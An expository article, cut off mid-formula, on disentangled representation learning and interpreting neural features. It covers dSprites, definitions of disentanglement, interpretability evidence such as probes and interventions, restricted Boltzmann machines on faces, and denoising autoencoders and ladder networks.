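# Disentangled representation learning and the interpretation of learned neural features

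## What it means to disentangle a representation and to interpret its features

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to represent each underlying cause of the data, such as an object's size or colour, in a separate part of a neural network's internal code. Interpreting learned features means trying to work out what the parts of a trained network's code stand for. The two subjects belong together because the numbers inside a network are unlabelled. Even when training has separated the causes neatly, a person still has to decide what each number tracks and may name it wrongly.

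Researchers usually test disentangling methods on simple artificial images, because they know which settings produced each one. For example, *dSprites* by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) contains 737,280 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing a single white shape. A program drew them by varying five settings: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (six values), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Every combination occurs exactly once. Each setting is a factor of variation, meaning one of the separate causes of differences in the data.

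A network that trains on dSprites receives only each picture's 4,096 pixels. An encoder turns the pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, called the picture's representation or code, and a decoder turns the code back into pixels. A network with both parts is an autoencoder. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, writes the encoder as f and the decoder as g. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction error ‖g(f(x)) − x‖² small for the training pictures x. Each number in the code is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity assumed to have produced the data, or the network's estimate of one. Bengio calls latent variables with no preset human meaning "anonymous".

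Suppose the code has three numbers and the pictures show a heart. Here are two codes a network might learn, with made-up values.

| Picture | Disentangled code | Entangled code |
|---|---|---|
| Heart at the start | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Same heart, moved right | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.1, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Same heart, larger | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.3 |
| Same heart, rotated | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 1.0, 0.7 |

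The three numbers in the disentangled code track horizontal position, size and rotation, so each change to the picture alters one number, whereas in the entangled code it alters two. The entangled numbers are sums (position plus size, size plus rotation, position plus rotation), and they lose no information. Adding the first to the third, subtracting the second and halving the result gives the position, for example. A decoder could therefore reconstruct the heart equally well from either code. Because low reconstruction error doesn't show that a code is disentangled, these methods also need an inductive bias, an assumption built into the model or its training that favours some solutions over others.

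The example uses a heart because a heart looks different at every rotation. A square looks the same after a turn of 90 degrees, and an ellipse after 180, so a picture of either shape matches more than one rotation. To avoid this ambiguity, the experiments in *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) used only orientations from 0 to 90 degrees, which left 184,320 images.

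Researchers do not agree on an exact definition of disentangling. The common informal one, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning*, take as their starting point, asks for latent variables that each respond to one factor and stay roughly constant when the others change. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, proposed a stricter version built on changes to the world. They imagine a grid on which a single object can move sideways, move up and down, or change colour. If T is one of those changes, w a state of this small world and c(w) its code, then there must be a matching change T′ in the code such that

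c(Tw) = T′c(w).

A code is disentangled if it meets two conditions. First, changing the world and then encoding it gives the same numbers as encoding it first and then making the corresponding change to the code. Second, the code splits into parts that each respond to only one kind of change. For example, moving an object sideways affects one part, moving it vertically affects another, and changing its colour affects a third. A part may contain several numbers.

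Under this definition, no code can give each axis of three-dimensional rotation its own part, even though it is natural to name three axes. The informal version hides this limit, which arises because the order of rotations matters. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another leaves it facing a different way than making the same turns in the opposite order. The definition also presupposes a particular way of dividing up the changes. Higgins and colleagues note that the same mathematics may permit divisions that mix colour with position, and they leave open how a learner should find the natural one.

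### Keeping information and discarding it

For many tasks, most of this detail is irrelevant. A program that only has to name the shape should answer "heart" wherever the heart is, and engineers often design for this. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, typically take the strongest response over a group of neighbouring positions and discard its location, which produces an invariant feature. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, distinguish building invariant features from disentangling: "The central difference is the preservation of information."

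Their example is a video of people who vary in identity, action and pose relative to the camera. A face recogniser can discard the action, and an action classifier can discard the identity. A representation used for both tasks has to keep both factors, and its designer often cannot tell beforehand which factors will matter. So they recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as possible.

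The goals of invariance and disentanglement overlap for a single number. In the table, the number for size is invariant to position, but the disentangled code keeps the position in another number. Some of the vision literature uses "disentangling" to mean removing nuisance variables, a usage that Higgins and colleagues do not adopt.

Principal component analysis, probably the oldest method for extracting features, finds the perpendicular directions along which the training data vary most and describes each example by its coordinates along the first few. These coordinates are uncorrelated, but each is only a weighted sum of the inputs. Stacking such layers gains nothing, because the result is still a weighted sum of the inputs. Bengio, Courville and Vincent add that summing features in this way cannot shift a pattern sideways or add colour to a grey one, which separate factors for position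 and colour would have to do. These limits explain the interest in networks that combine features nonlinearly.

One hope for disentangled representations was that systems could reuse what they learned. If position, size and shape have their own numbers, a new task can use only the ones it needs, and what a system learns about size from hearts on the left should also apply to hearts on the right. Bengio and colleagues saw support for such reuse in two 2011 contests on transferring knowledge between tasks. Representation-learning methods won both, but this does not establish that the winning representations had separated anything. Wang and colleagues also stress control, since changing the size number and running the decoder can produce a larger heart, and legibility, since a person could in principle read such a code.

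### Recovered factors and human concepts

A neuron is one computing unit of a network, and it produces one number, its activation, for each input. A concept is a category that people use and can name, such as "door" or "past tense". The word "feature" is used less consistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that, depending on the author, it can mean a neuron, a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of many neurons) or a component of a larger circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out another ambiguity: some writers use "feature" for the thing inside the network, and others for the thing outside that it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The internal sense is more useful. In that sense, a feature is a neuron, latent dimension or direction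 that somebody treats as a unit of meaning, whether or not it has been shown to stand for a concept.

Disentanglement concerns whether training recovered the factors that produced the data, while interpretation concerns whether those factors, or whatever the network learned instead, match concepts that people have.

Researchers can check whether a model has recovered the factors in dSprites because the dataset records their values for each image. Nobody has such a record for photographs or English text, and the factors there may not even be independent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pendulum in front of a lamp, where the lamp's position and the pendulum's angle together determine the shadow's position and length.

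Recovering the factors behind the data does not guarantee a match with human concepts. Under the definition of Higgins and colleagues, a code that records an object's place along two diagonals captures position completely, but neither number alone gives the object's left-right position. Freiesleben speculates in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that, for pure prediction, there are probably many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), extends the word "concept" to reusable units of information that have no natural human description. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true breakdown into parts. They consider a breakdown good if it helps people explain, predict or change what the network does, and different purposes may favour different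 breakdowns. This view is easier to accept for a language model than for a network trained on dSprites, because the dSprites data have a recorded set of causes.

### Four kinds of evidence for what a feature means

Most learned features have no names, so people work out what they mean after training. This is called post-hoc interpretation, and it relies on four kinds of evidence.

The simplest way to interpret a feature is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can badly mislead. They ran four collections of text through BERT, a language model from Google, and sorted the sentences by how strongly each activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences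 from Wikipedia passages opened with a date, and those from novels had characters pulling things out of briefcases and pockets. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the top-ten lists for neurons, but also in 82 percent of the lists for directions picked at random. For random sets of sentences, the figure was 14 percent.

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Neuron 221 looks like a case of this, but Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to geometry. Each text collection occupies its own region of BERT's space, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common. Inspecting only the top inputs can also miss things a model has learned. In *Towards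 Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), the top inputs did not reveal a bias that the model was known to have learned, but inputs with middling activations did.

A more systematic check is to take inputs that people have labelled for a concept and test whether the feature's activation predicts the label. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of activations, does this for a whole layer at once. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it or that any one feature stands for the concept. On the entangled code in the table, a probe with weights of ½, −½ and ½ would recover the position perfectly, although none of the three numbers alone represents position. Barez and colleagues also warn that a probe for parts of speech may be detecting how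 common each word is. One control is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

Intervention means changing a feature and observing what happens to the output. In a latent traversal, one varies a single latent dimension, holds the others fixed and looks at the decoded images. Higgins and colleagues did this with an autoencoder trained on their grid world, varying each dimension from −2 to 2. They found that the network had roughly separated horizontal position, vertical position and shade, but had lost the fact that an object leaving one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite one. Ablation removes a feature, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Steering changes a feature while the network runs, often by adding a multiple α of its direction v to the activations h, so that later layers receive h + αv.

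Only intervention directly tests cause and effect, but its results can mislead. An ablation may change nothing even though the network had been using the feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on large language models, in which ablating one component activated others that are normally dormant, and this hid the importance of the ablated component. Steering can instead overstate a feature's importance, because it may change the output by a route that the network does not ordinarily use. It therefore makes sense to ask for more than one kind of evidence. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) borrow a two-part test from Freiesleben, under which a part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the role that the concept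 plays in the prediction.

The remaining kind of evidence is a verbal description that predicts the feature's activity. In the automated version, a language model reads passages on which the feature is active and writes a description of it. The model then uses the description to guess the activations on other passages, and the description's score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Ronge and colleagues examined features of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, that had machine-written descriptions. The features had been extracted by a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. One feature, described as "references to coffee", was active on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin", because it responded to the fragment "coff". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five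 people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The activations and the intervention both linked the feature to "coffin", which the description had missed, presumably because few of the passages used to write it mentioned coffins.

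## Restricted Boltzmann machines on images of faces

A restricted Boltzmann machine is a two-layer network that learns which patterns are common in its training data. Paul Smolensky described it in 1986, and Geoffrey Hinton published contrastive divergence, the best-known way of training it, in 2002. Around 2010 the model was a standard tool for learning features from unlabelled images, alongside its main alternative, the denoising autoencoder.

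The visible units v hold the data, for instance one unit per pixel, with 1 for black and 0 for white. The hidden units h are latent variables that also take the values 0 and 1, and together they form the machine's representation of the image. A weight Wᵢⱼ connects visible unit i to hidden unit j. There are no connections within a layer, hence "restricted". Every joint setting of the two layers has an energy

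E(v,h) = −b·v − c·h − vᵀWh,

where b and c are biases that make individual units more or less likely to be on. The probability of a setting is e^(−E)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible settings, so settings with low energy are likely.

Suppose the image is fixed. Switching hidden unit j from 0 to 1 lowers the energy by cⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ, whatever the other hidden units are doing. It follows that

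P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(cⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A simple example machine has two pixels and one hidden unit, with weights 2 and −1 and a hidden bias of −0.5. If only the first pixel is black, the unit's input is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and it switches on with probability σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. If both pixels are black, the input falls to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. If only the second is black, the probability is 0.18. The unit is therefore a weak detector of a black first pixel paired with a white second pixel.

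Training tries to make the training images more probable. The ideal change to a weight is proportional to the average of vᵢhⱼ on the data minus its average on images that the machine generates. The second average is too expensive to compute exactly for a large machine, because Z has a term for every possible setting. Contrastive divergence replaces it with a very short run of the machine:

1. Set the visible units to a training image and sample the hidden units.
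2. Sample a new image from those hidden values, using P(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ). This is the reconstruction.
3. Compute the hidden probabilities for the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight by a small learning rate times the difference between vᵢhⱼ on the training image and vᵢhⱼ on the reconstruction. The hidden probabilities can stand in for hⱼ.

In one training step, the two-pixel machine receives the image (1, 0), its hidden unit turns on, and the reconstruction is (1, 1). The probability that the hidden unit is on is 0.82 given the image and 0.62 given the reconstruction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × (0.82 − 0.62) = 0.02 and the second falls by 0.1 × 0.62 ≈ 0.06. The lower second weight makes the machine less likely to blacken the second pixel when the hidden unit is on.

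Di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi (2025), in *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, warn that a machine trained with contrastive divergence may still generate poor samples, mainly because the short sampling runs do not converge. A common variant, persistent contrastive divergence, continues the runs from one weight update to the next.

### Why interacting factors have to multiply

Two obvious factors of variation in photographs of faces are the person's identity and their expression. The pixels can differ greatly between two people with the same expression, but may barely change when one person changes expression. Desjardins, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling*, wanted a model that would represent the two factors separately without labels for either.

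An ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine is badly suited to disentangling factors of variation. When its pixels take real values, each active hidden unit adds a fixed pattern to the expected image. Consider images of a single dot that is red or blue and sits on the left or the right. If colour and position had separate units, "red, left" plus "blue, right" would have the same total as "red, right" plus "blue, left", since both pairs use the same four patterns. But the totals should differ, because the first pair has red on the left and the second has blue there. The machine can represent all four images by giving each combination its own unit, which leaves the factors entangled.

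Multiplying the colour and position units solves the problem. The machine stores a pattern for each combination and produces it only when the matching colour and position units are both on. Joshua Tenenbaum and William Freeman had used products of this kind in 2000 to separate a letter's identity from its font, but with supervision about the factors.

Desjardins and colleagues started from a spike-and-slab machine, in which each hidden feature has a binary "spike" for whether it is present and a real-valued "slab" for how strongly. They split the spike into three interacting units, f, g and h, and arranged them in blocks. Apart from a scaling of the pixels, the expected image is

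Σ Wᵢⱼₖ sᵢⱼₖ gᵢₖ hⱼₖ fₖ,

summed over i, j and k. Here fₖ switches block k on or off, gᵢₖ selects a row of the block, hⱼₖ selects a column, and the slab sᵢⱼₖ scales the pattern Wᵢⱼₖ where they cross. A 5 × 5 block has 25 patterns but needs only ten row and column units. If the patterns were edges whose orientation varied by row and whose colour varied by column, the g units would record orientation whatever the colour, and the h units colour whatever the orientation.

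The products make the machine harder to run because whether a row unit should be on now depends on which column units are on. The simple formula for hidden probabilities no longer applies, and the model is strictly no longer "restricted". Desjardins and colleagues instead estimated f, g and h in turn, each time using the current estimates of the other two, until the values stopped changing. Small blocks kept this manageable but limited the machine to separating factors that interacted within one block.

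### What happened on the faces

A toy dataset gave the cleanest result. Each image was a strip 20 pixels wide with X-shaped figures in up to five positions, all in one of eight colours. A machine with a single 3 × 5 block learned rows that tracked colour and columns that tracked position. The units still did not correspond one-to-one to colour names, since three binary units can represent eight colours only in combination.

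The main experiment used the Toronto Face Dataset of 48 × 48 greyscale faces. Desjardins and colleagues trained their machines on the large unlabelled part of the dataset, then trained a linear classifier on the machines' codes to sort the labelled faces into seven categories, such as anger, fear and neutral. For grouped models they tried both the full code, which has a number for every pattern, and a shorter "factored" code built from the spike units. The machines below had about 5,000 patterns each, and the figures are test accuracies averaged over five splits of the data.

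| Machine | Factored code | Full code |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | – | 76.3% |
| Groups of 5, one kind of spike | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| 3 × 3 blocks | 77.4% | 75.9% |
| 5 × 5 blocks | 73.3% | 75.3% |

The 77.4 percent is weak evidence that the machine had disentangled something useful, though Desjardins and colleagues took it as confirmation. The machine beat the ungrouped one by 1.1 points, and with about 3,000 patterns the two tied at 75.7 percent. The 5 × 5 blocks did worse than no grouping. A classifier on the raw pixels reached 71.5 percent, and a deeper network from 2011 reached 82.4 percent. The experiment also measured only how well the code predicted emotion, so it could not show that the units for emotion were free of information about identity.

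### Reading hidden units from pictures and tests

Researchers usually interpreted a hidden unit by drawing its weights. A unit in the first layer has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be drawn as an image of the pattern that excites it. Desjardins and colleagues drew these patterns for two blocks of a 5 × 5 machine. One block had specialised in happy, fearful and neutral faces, and the other in happy and angry ones. Within each block, the g units seemed to vary with emotion and the h units with identity.

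These pictures are weaker evidence for the interpretation than they seem. Nobody measured the separation, and the block size used here was the one that did poorly in the classification test. Desjardins and colleagues had also added the labelled photographs, without their labels, to this machine's training images because the actors' posed emotions made expression stand out more. Emotion appeared separately in each block, so no single unit represented happiness across all faces.

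A more objective test already existed. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, measured how a unit's response held up as one factor changed. They set a threshold for each unit so that it "fired" on about 1 percent of random inputs. Then they took the inputs that excited it most, altered them slightly, and counted how often it still fired. The score is

S = (firing rate on the altered inputs) / (firing rate on random inputs).

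A unit that still fires on 30 percent of the altered inputs scores 0.30/0.01 = 30. Dividing by the random rate stops a unit from scoring well just by firing all the time.

Some alterations were shifts and rotations of striped patterns. Others came from video at 60 frames per second, where the altered version was the same patch of the picture up to five frames earlier or later. Using video made it possible to test changes that are hard to synthesise, such as an object turning in depth.

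Goodfellow and colleagues found that single-layer autoencoders scored 25.9 when trained without constraints and 32.4 with the best mix of penalties on frequent activation and large weights. Stacking up to three layers helped only modestly, and the deeper networks were slightly less tolerant of shifts but more tolerant of rotation. The researchers also tested a convolutional deep belief network, which stacks Boltzmann machines and reuses the same weights across the image. Its score rose from 15.2 in the first layer to 23.0 in the second for shifts in video, and from 10.7 to 19.3 for rotation in depth. The network's design guarantees some tolerance to small shifts, but not to rotation in depth.

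The score measures what a unit ignores, not what it responds to. Networks with fine-grained, high-frequency weights also scored fairly well, though below good edge detectors. The tests cover only small changes, and only those that someone chose to film. When Goodfellow and colleagues looked for units that were informative about the object categories in a standard photo collection, none of their networks gave good results. Disentangling also requires that some other unit represent what this one ignores, which a unit-by-unit score cannot establish. Desjardins and colleagues did not report a stronger check on the face machine, in which they would have varied expression with identity fixed, and then identity with expression fixed, while recording both sets of units.

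Both ways of interpreting units are still in use. *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling* (2025) describes hidden units by images of their weights, which look like the strokes and loops of digits. In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023), Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues proposed new measures of invariance, arguing that nobody had characterised it for most network models.

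### Keeping a label out of chosen units

A different approach is to choose in advance which concept a unit should represent. Many methods of this kind train a second network, called an adversary, to predict a label such as "wears glasses" from the first network's code, while training the first network to prevent this. This training is often unstable. *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries* (Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Cocco and Monasson, 2023) replaces the adversary with a constraint on the weights.

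For each pixel i, they compute qᵢ, the covariance between that pixel and the label. The list q points from the average face without glasses to the average face with them. They then require that every constrained hidden unit satisfy

Σᵢ qᵢwᵢ = 0,

which makes the unit's input uncorrelated with the label. To enforce this, they subtract from the weights whatever part of them lies along q after each update. Take the two-pixel unit with weights (2, −1), and suppose q = (0.2, 0.1). The sum is 0.3, and subtracting 6q gives weights of (0.8, −1.6), for which it is zero. If one hidden unit is exempt, it tends to pick up what the others may not. Labels are needed only to estimate q, so most of the training data can be unlabelled.

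They tried this on CelebA, reducing its 202,599 celebrity photographs to 64 × 64 black-and-white images and using a machine with 5,000 hidden units. When every unit was constrained, the generated faces were ambiguous, with darkened eyes or a slightly open mouth. Exempting one unit and flipping it partway through sampling added or removed glasses or a smile, while most of the face was still the same just after the flip. This intervention provides direct evidence, although for faces the evidence comes from looking at samples.

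The method was easier to check on a standard physics model of a magnet, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. The label was the direction in which most of them pointed. The exempt unit learned nearly equal weights for every site on the grid, so it in effect added up their directions, and flipping the unit reversed the direction of the majority.

On handwritten zeros and ones, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues found that a linear probe on the constrained units identified the digit no better than chance, but larger classifiers recovered it almost perfectly. A stricter constraint, which also matches how inputs vary together in the two classes, removed a sizeable part of the information about the digit and made the generated digits worse. With one unit exempt, the milder constraint lowered the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the machine fits the data, by about 10 percent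 for digits, 3 percent for a family of proteins and almost nothing for the magnet.

The exempt unit matches a human concept because people supplied the labels. It is therefore a weaker but more dependable answer than the one Desjardins and colleagues had hoped for. However, the "glasses" unit's weights roughly follow a difference between two averages, so they can also reflect anything that tends to appear with glasses in the photographs.

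Deep networks have since overtaken Boltzmann machines on many tasks, but biologists still use Boltzmann machines, partly because their weights are easy to inspect. In *Designing Molecular RNA Switches with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Hardouin and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine, without the label constraint, on natural RNA molecules that change shape when they bind a particular chemical. One hidden unit favoured letters that pair up along a known helix of the molecule, so biology independently supported its interpretation. They tested 476 designs in the laboratory. About 30 percent of those that the model scored highly changed shape as intended, which supports the model as a whole more than the interpretation of any one unit.

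*Classifications in modular restricted Boltzmann machines* (2026) uses "disentangling" in another sense, to mean starting several modules from the same mixture of stored patterns and having each settle on a different pattern.

*From Scarce Functional Labels to Label-Aware Generation in Homologous Protein Families* (Rosset, Weigt and Zamponi, 2025; revised June 2026) is closer to the 2022 method, which it cites as a forerunner. The researchers add a label variable connected to the hidden units, instead of constraining weights, and fix it to the type of protein they want. On a large family of bacterial signalling proteins with eight types, the machine reproduced each type accurately when every training sequence had a label. With 100 labelled sequences, and the rest only distantly related to them, it was unreliable even after a classifier had filled in the missing labels. With about 1,000 labelled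 sequences, it worked reasonably well.

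## Denoising autoencoders and ladder networks

A denoising autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct an original input from a damaged version. Researchers had trained networks to repair patterns as early as 1987, but for use as memories. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, used the method to learn useful features. They prepared the layers of a deep network this way, one at a time, before training it on labels. Restricted Boltzmann machines were also used for this purpose at the time. The ladder network, which dates from 2014, is a denoising autoencoder with extra connections that allow the lower layers to represent detail so that the upper layers don't have to.

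An ordinary autoencoder can avoid learning anything. If its code has as many numbers as the input, it can simply copy the input and reconstruct it perfectly. The traditional remedy is a short code. However, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, noted that short, dense codes tend to entangle information, so that changing one aspect of the input alters every number in the code. Damaging the input makes copying a poor strategy whatever the length of the code. A training step goes as follows:

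1. Take a training input x and make a damaged copy x̃, for instance by setting a random quarter of the pixels to 0.
2. Run the damaged copy through the encoder and decoder to get g(f(x̃)).
3. Adjust both networks to reduce ‖g(f(x̃)) − x‖², the squared distance to the clean input.

The damage to an input changes each time the input is used. The network can fill in missing pixels only because pixels depend on one another, so its hidden units have to capture some of these dependencies. The amount of damage affects which ones they capture. Suppose each pixel nearly always matches one particular neighbour. If a single pixel is missing, the network can copy that neighbour and ignore the rest of the picture. But when half the pixels are missing, the neighbour is often missing too, and the network then has to use larger patterns.

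### Learning which way the data lie

The simplest case has only one number per input. Suppose the clean values x follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the damage consists of adding independent noise with variance 0.25. If a denoiser multiplies the noisy value by a, its average squared error is

(1 − a)² × 1 + a² × 0.25.

The first term is the part of the signal the denoiser removes, and the second is the noise it lets through. The total is smallest when a = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the best guess for a noisy value of 2 is 1.6. The average error is then 0.2, compared with 0.25 for leaving the value alone. Valpola (2014) explains in *From Neural PCA to Deep Unsupervised Learning* that, more generally, the best multiplier for bell-curve data is the variance of the data divided by the variance of the data plus that of the noise.

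Shrinking helps because values near 0 are more common than values far from it. A reading of 2 is more likely to be a smaller value that noise pushed up than a larger one that noise pushed down. The correction, −0.2x̃, therefore points towards the region where data are dense and grows with distance from 0. Vincent and colleagues describe the same effect for images. Realistic images fill only a thin, curved sheet in the space of possible pixel settings, and corrupting an image usually moves it off the sheet. The denoiser learns to move the image back, taking bigger steps when it is further away, and the code can act as coordinates on the sheet.

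For bell-curve noise with variance s², the best correction has an exact formula:

x̂ − x̃ = s² × d log p(x̃)/dx̃,

where x̂ is the denoised value and p is the probability density of the noisy data. In the example, the noisy data have variance 1.25, so the slope of log p is −x̃/1.25. Multiplying by 0.25 gives −0.2x̃ again. A good denoiser thus contains an estimate of the direction in which an input becomes more probable, even though its training never mentions probabilities.

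Diffusion models, the image generators behind many text-to-image systems, rely on this fact. During training, a network learns to remove noise added at many different strengths. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, looked for features in a text-to-image diffusion model. They used sparse autoencoders, which, unlike denoising autoencoders, are used to break up the activations of a network that has already been trained. Even before the first denoising step was complete, the locations of the active features predicted the layout of the final scene surprisingly well. Intervening on features could change the layout in the early steps and the style in the middle ones, but only fine texture near the end.

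A low denoising loss, like a low reconstruction error, does not show that a code is disentangled. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the hidden units of a denoising autoencoder follow separate factors.

### Looking inside deeper layers

Vincent and colleagues first plotted the weights of hidden units trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When the inputs were not corrupted, many of the plots were nearly uniform grey. As corruption increased, more units became recognisable detectors of blobs and strokes, and at the highest corruption levels a few resembled whole characters.

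They also tested networks with three hidden layers on harder versions of the digits. On rotated digits over photographic backgrounds, the denoising autoencoders had an error of 44.5 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for a stack of ordinary autoencoders and 47.4 percent for a stack of Boltzmann machines. When the background was random pixels, however, the Boltzmann machines had a lower error than the denoising autoencoders, 6.7 percent compared with 10.4 percent. As with the emotion scores for faces, these results cannot show whether rotation or background had its own units.

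Drawing weights works only for the first layer, because units further up have weights to other hidden units instead of pixels. Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, addressed this with activation maximisation, which searches for the input that excites a chosen unit most. If h(x) is the unit's activation on input x, the goal is

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

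The image's length is fixed at ρ because the search might otherwise raise the activation indefinitely by making the image more intense. The search starts from a random image and does not change the network's weights. At each step it calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and rescales the image to length ρ.

For a first-layer unit, activation maximisation produces a scaled copy of the unit's weights. For example, among inputs of length 1, the two-pixel unit with weights 2 and −1 responds most to (0.89, −0.45). The method thus extends the older weight pictures to deeper layers. Erhan and colleagues tried it on stacked denoising autoencoders and stacked Boltzmann machines, and found that different random starting images usually led to much the same picture.

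Like a list of top inputs, such a picture does not show a unit's moderate responses. A single search will also find at most one of the things a polysemantic unit responds to, and the resulting image may look like nothing in the training data.

### Sentiment and product type in Amazon reviews

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, offered more direct evidence that denoising can separate factors. They wanted to train a classifier on reviews of one kind of product and use it to tell positive from negative reviews of another. This is hard because reviewers use different words for different products. A kitchen appliance may be "sturdy" or "malfunctioning", while a film is "thrilling" or "horrific".

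The main dataset contained reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Each category had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, plus between 3,586 and 5,945 without labels. Glorot and colleagues represented each review as a list of zeros and ones recording which of the 5,000 most frequent words and word pairs it contained. They trained a denoising autoencoder with 5,000 hidden units on reviews from all four categories, ignoring the labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the labelled reviews from one category and tested it on the others. The best results usually came when each word present in a review had an 80 percent chance of being deleted during the autoencoder's training.

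A classifier using features from denoising autoencoders had an average error of 16.7 percent on reviews of a new kind of product, compared with 24.3 percent for the same classifier on the raw words and 21.3 percent for an earlier method of aligning vocabularies. On a larger collection, with more than 340,000 reviews of 22 kinds of products, three layers of denoising autoencoders reduced the error from 14.5 to 10.9 percent. An ordinary neural network trained only on labelled reviews reached 13.9 percent, so most of the gain came from the unlabelled text.

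Product types were easier to tell apart from the hidden units than from the raw words. This was puzzling because, according to an influential theory from 2007, transfer should work best when a classifier cannot tell from the representation which kind of product a review is about. Glorot and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder had put sentiment and product type into different units, so that a sentiment classifier could ignore the product type.

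To check, they trained classifiers with a penalty that made them rely on few features. Six classifiers told two kinds of products apart, one for each possible pair. Five recognised sentiment, one for each kind of product and one for all of them together. They then counted how many tasks of each sort used each feature. Many of the raw words were used for both sorts of task. The hidden units overlapped far less, with some used only for sentiment tasks and others only for product tasks.

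This is better evidence of disentangling than the error rates, because it covers two known factors at once. But the separation was partial, and Glorot and colleagues showed it in a chart without quantifying the overlap. The penalty may also exaggerate the separation. When two features carry similar information, a classifier trained with this penalty often keeps one and drops the other, so a unit that the sentiment classifier doesn't use may still vary with sentiment. As with the face machine, varying one factor at a time would have been a stricter test.

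### How a ladder network works

An autoencoder has trouble learning abstract features because its top layer has to store everything the decoder needs. Valpola's example is a unit that detects faces. Knowing that a picture contains a face does little to reduce the reconstruction error unless the code also records where the face is, how large it is and which way it points. A classifier should discard whatever does not affect the label, so the two objectives conflict when one network is trained for both.

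Valpola's solution was to connect each layer of the encoder directly to the matching layer of the decoder. Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks*, combined this design with training on labels. Their network has three paths:

- The clean encoder turns the input x into successive layers of activations z⁽¹⁾, z⁽²⁾ and so on, up to z⁽ᴸ⁾, and then into a predicted label.
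- The noisy encoder has the same weights, but adds noise to the input and to every layer. Its activations are z̃⁽ˡ⁾.
- The decoder works from the top down. At each layer it combines its reconstruction of the layer above with the noisy activations that arrive through the sideways connection, and produces a denoised estimate ẑ⁽ˡ⁾.

If t is the correct label of an input and ỹ the prediction of the noisy encoder, the total cost is

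C = −(1/N) Σ log P(ỹ = t | x) + Σₗ (λₗ/(M mₗ)) Σ ‖z⁽ˡ⁾ − ẑ⁽ˡ⁾‖².

The first part penalises wrong predictions on only the N labelled examples. The second adds up the denoising errors of all layers, from the input (layer 0) to the top, over all M training inputs, labelled or not. Here mₗ is the number of units in layer l, and λₗ is the weight on that layer's error. In the best network for 100 labels, λ was 1,000 for the input, 10 for the first hidden layer and 0.1 for the rest. After training, the clean encoder alone classifies new inputs.

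Hidden units that always give the same value are very easy to denoise, so the network could reduce the denoising loss by making its units constant. To prevent this, Rasmus and colleagues rescale each unit to have mean 0 and variance 1 across each small batch of examples, and put the decoder's estimates on the same scale before comparing the two.

The decoder denoises each unit with a more flexible version of the 0.8 rule,

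ẑ = μ + v(z̃ − μ),

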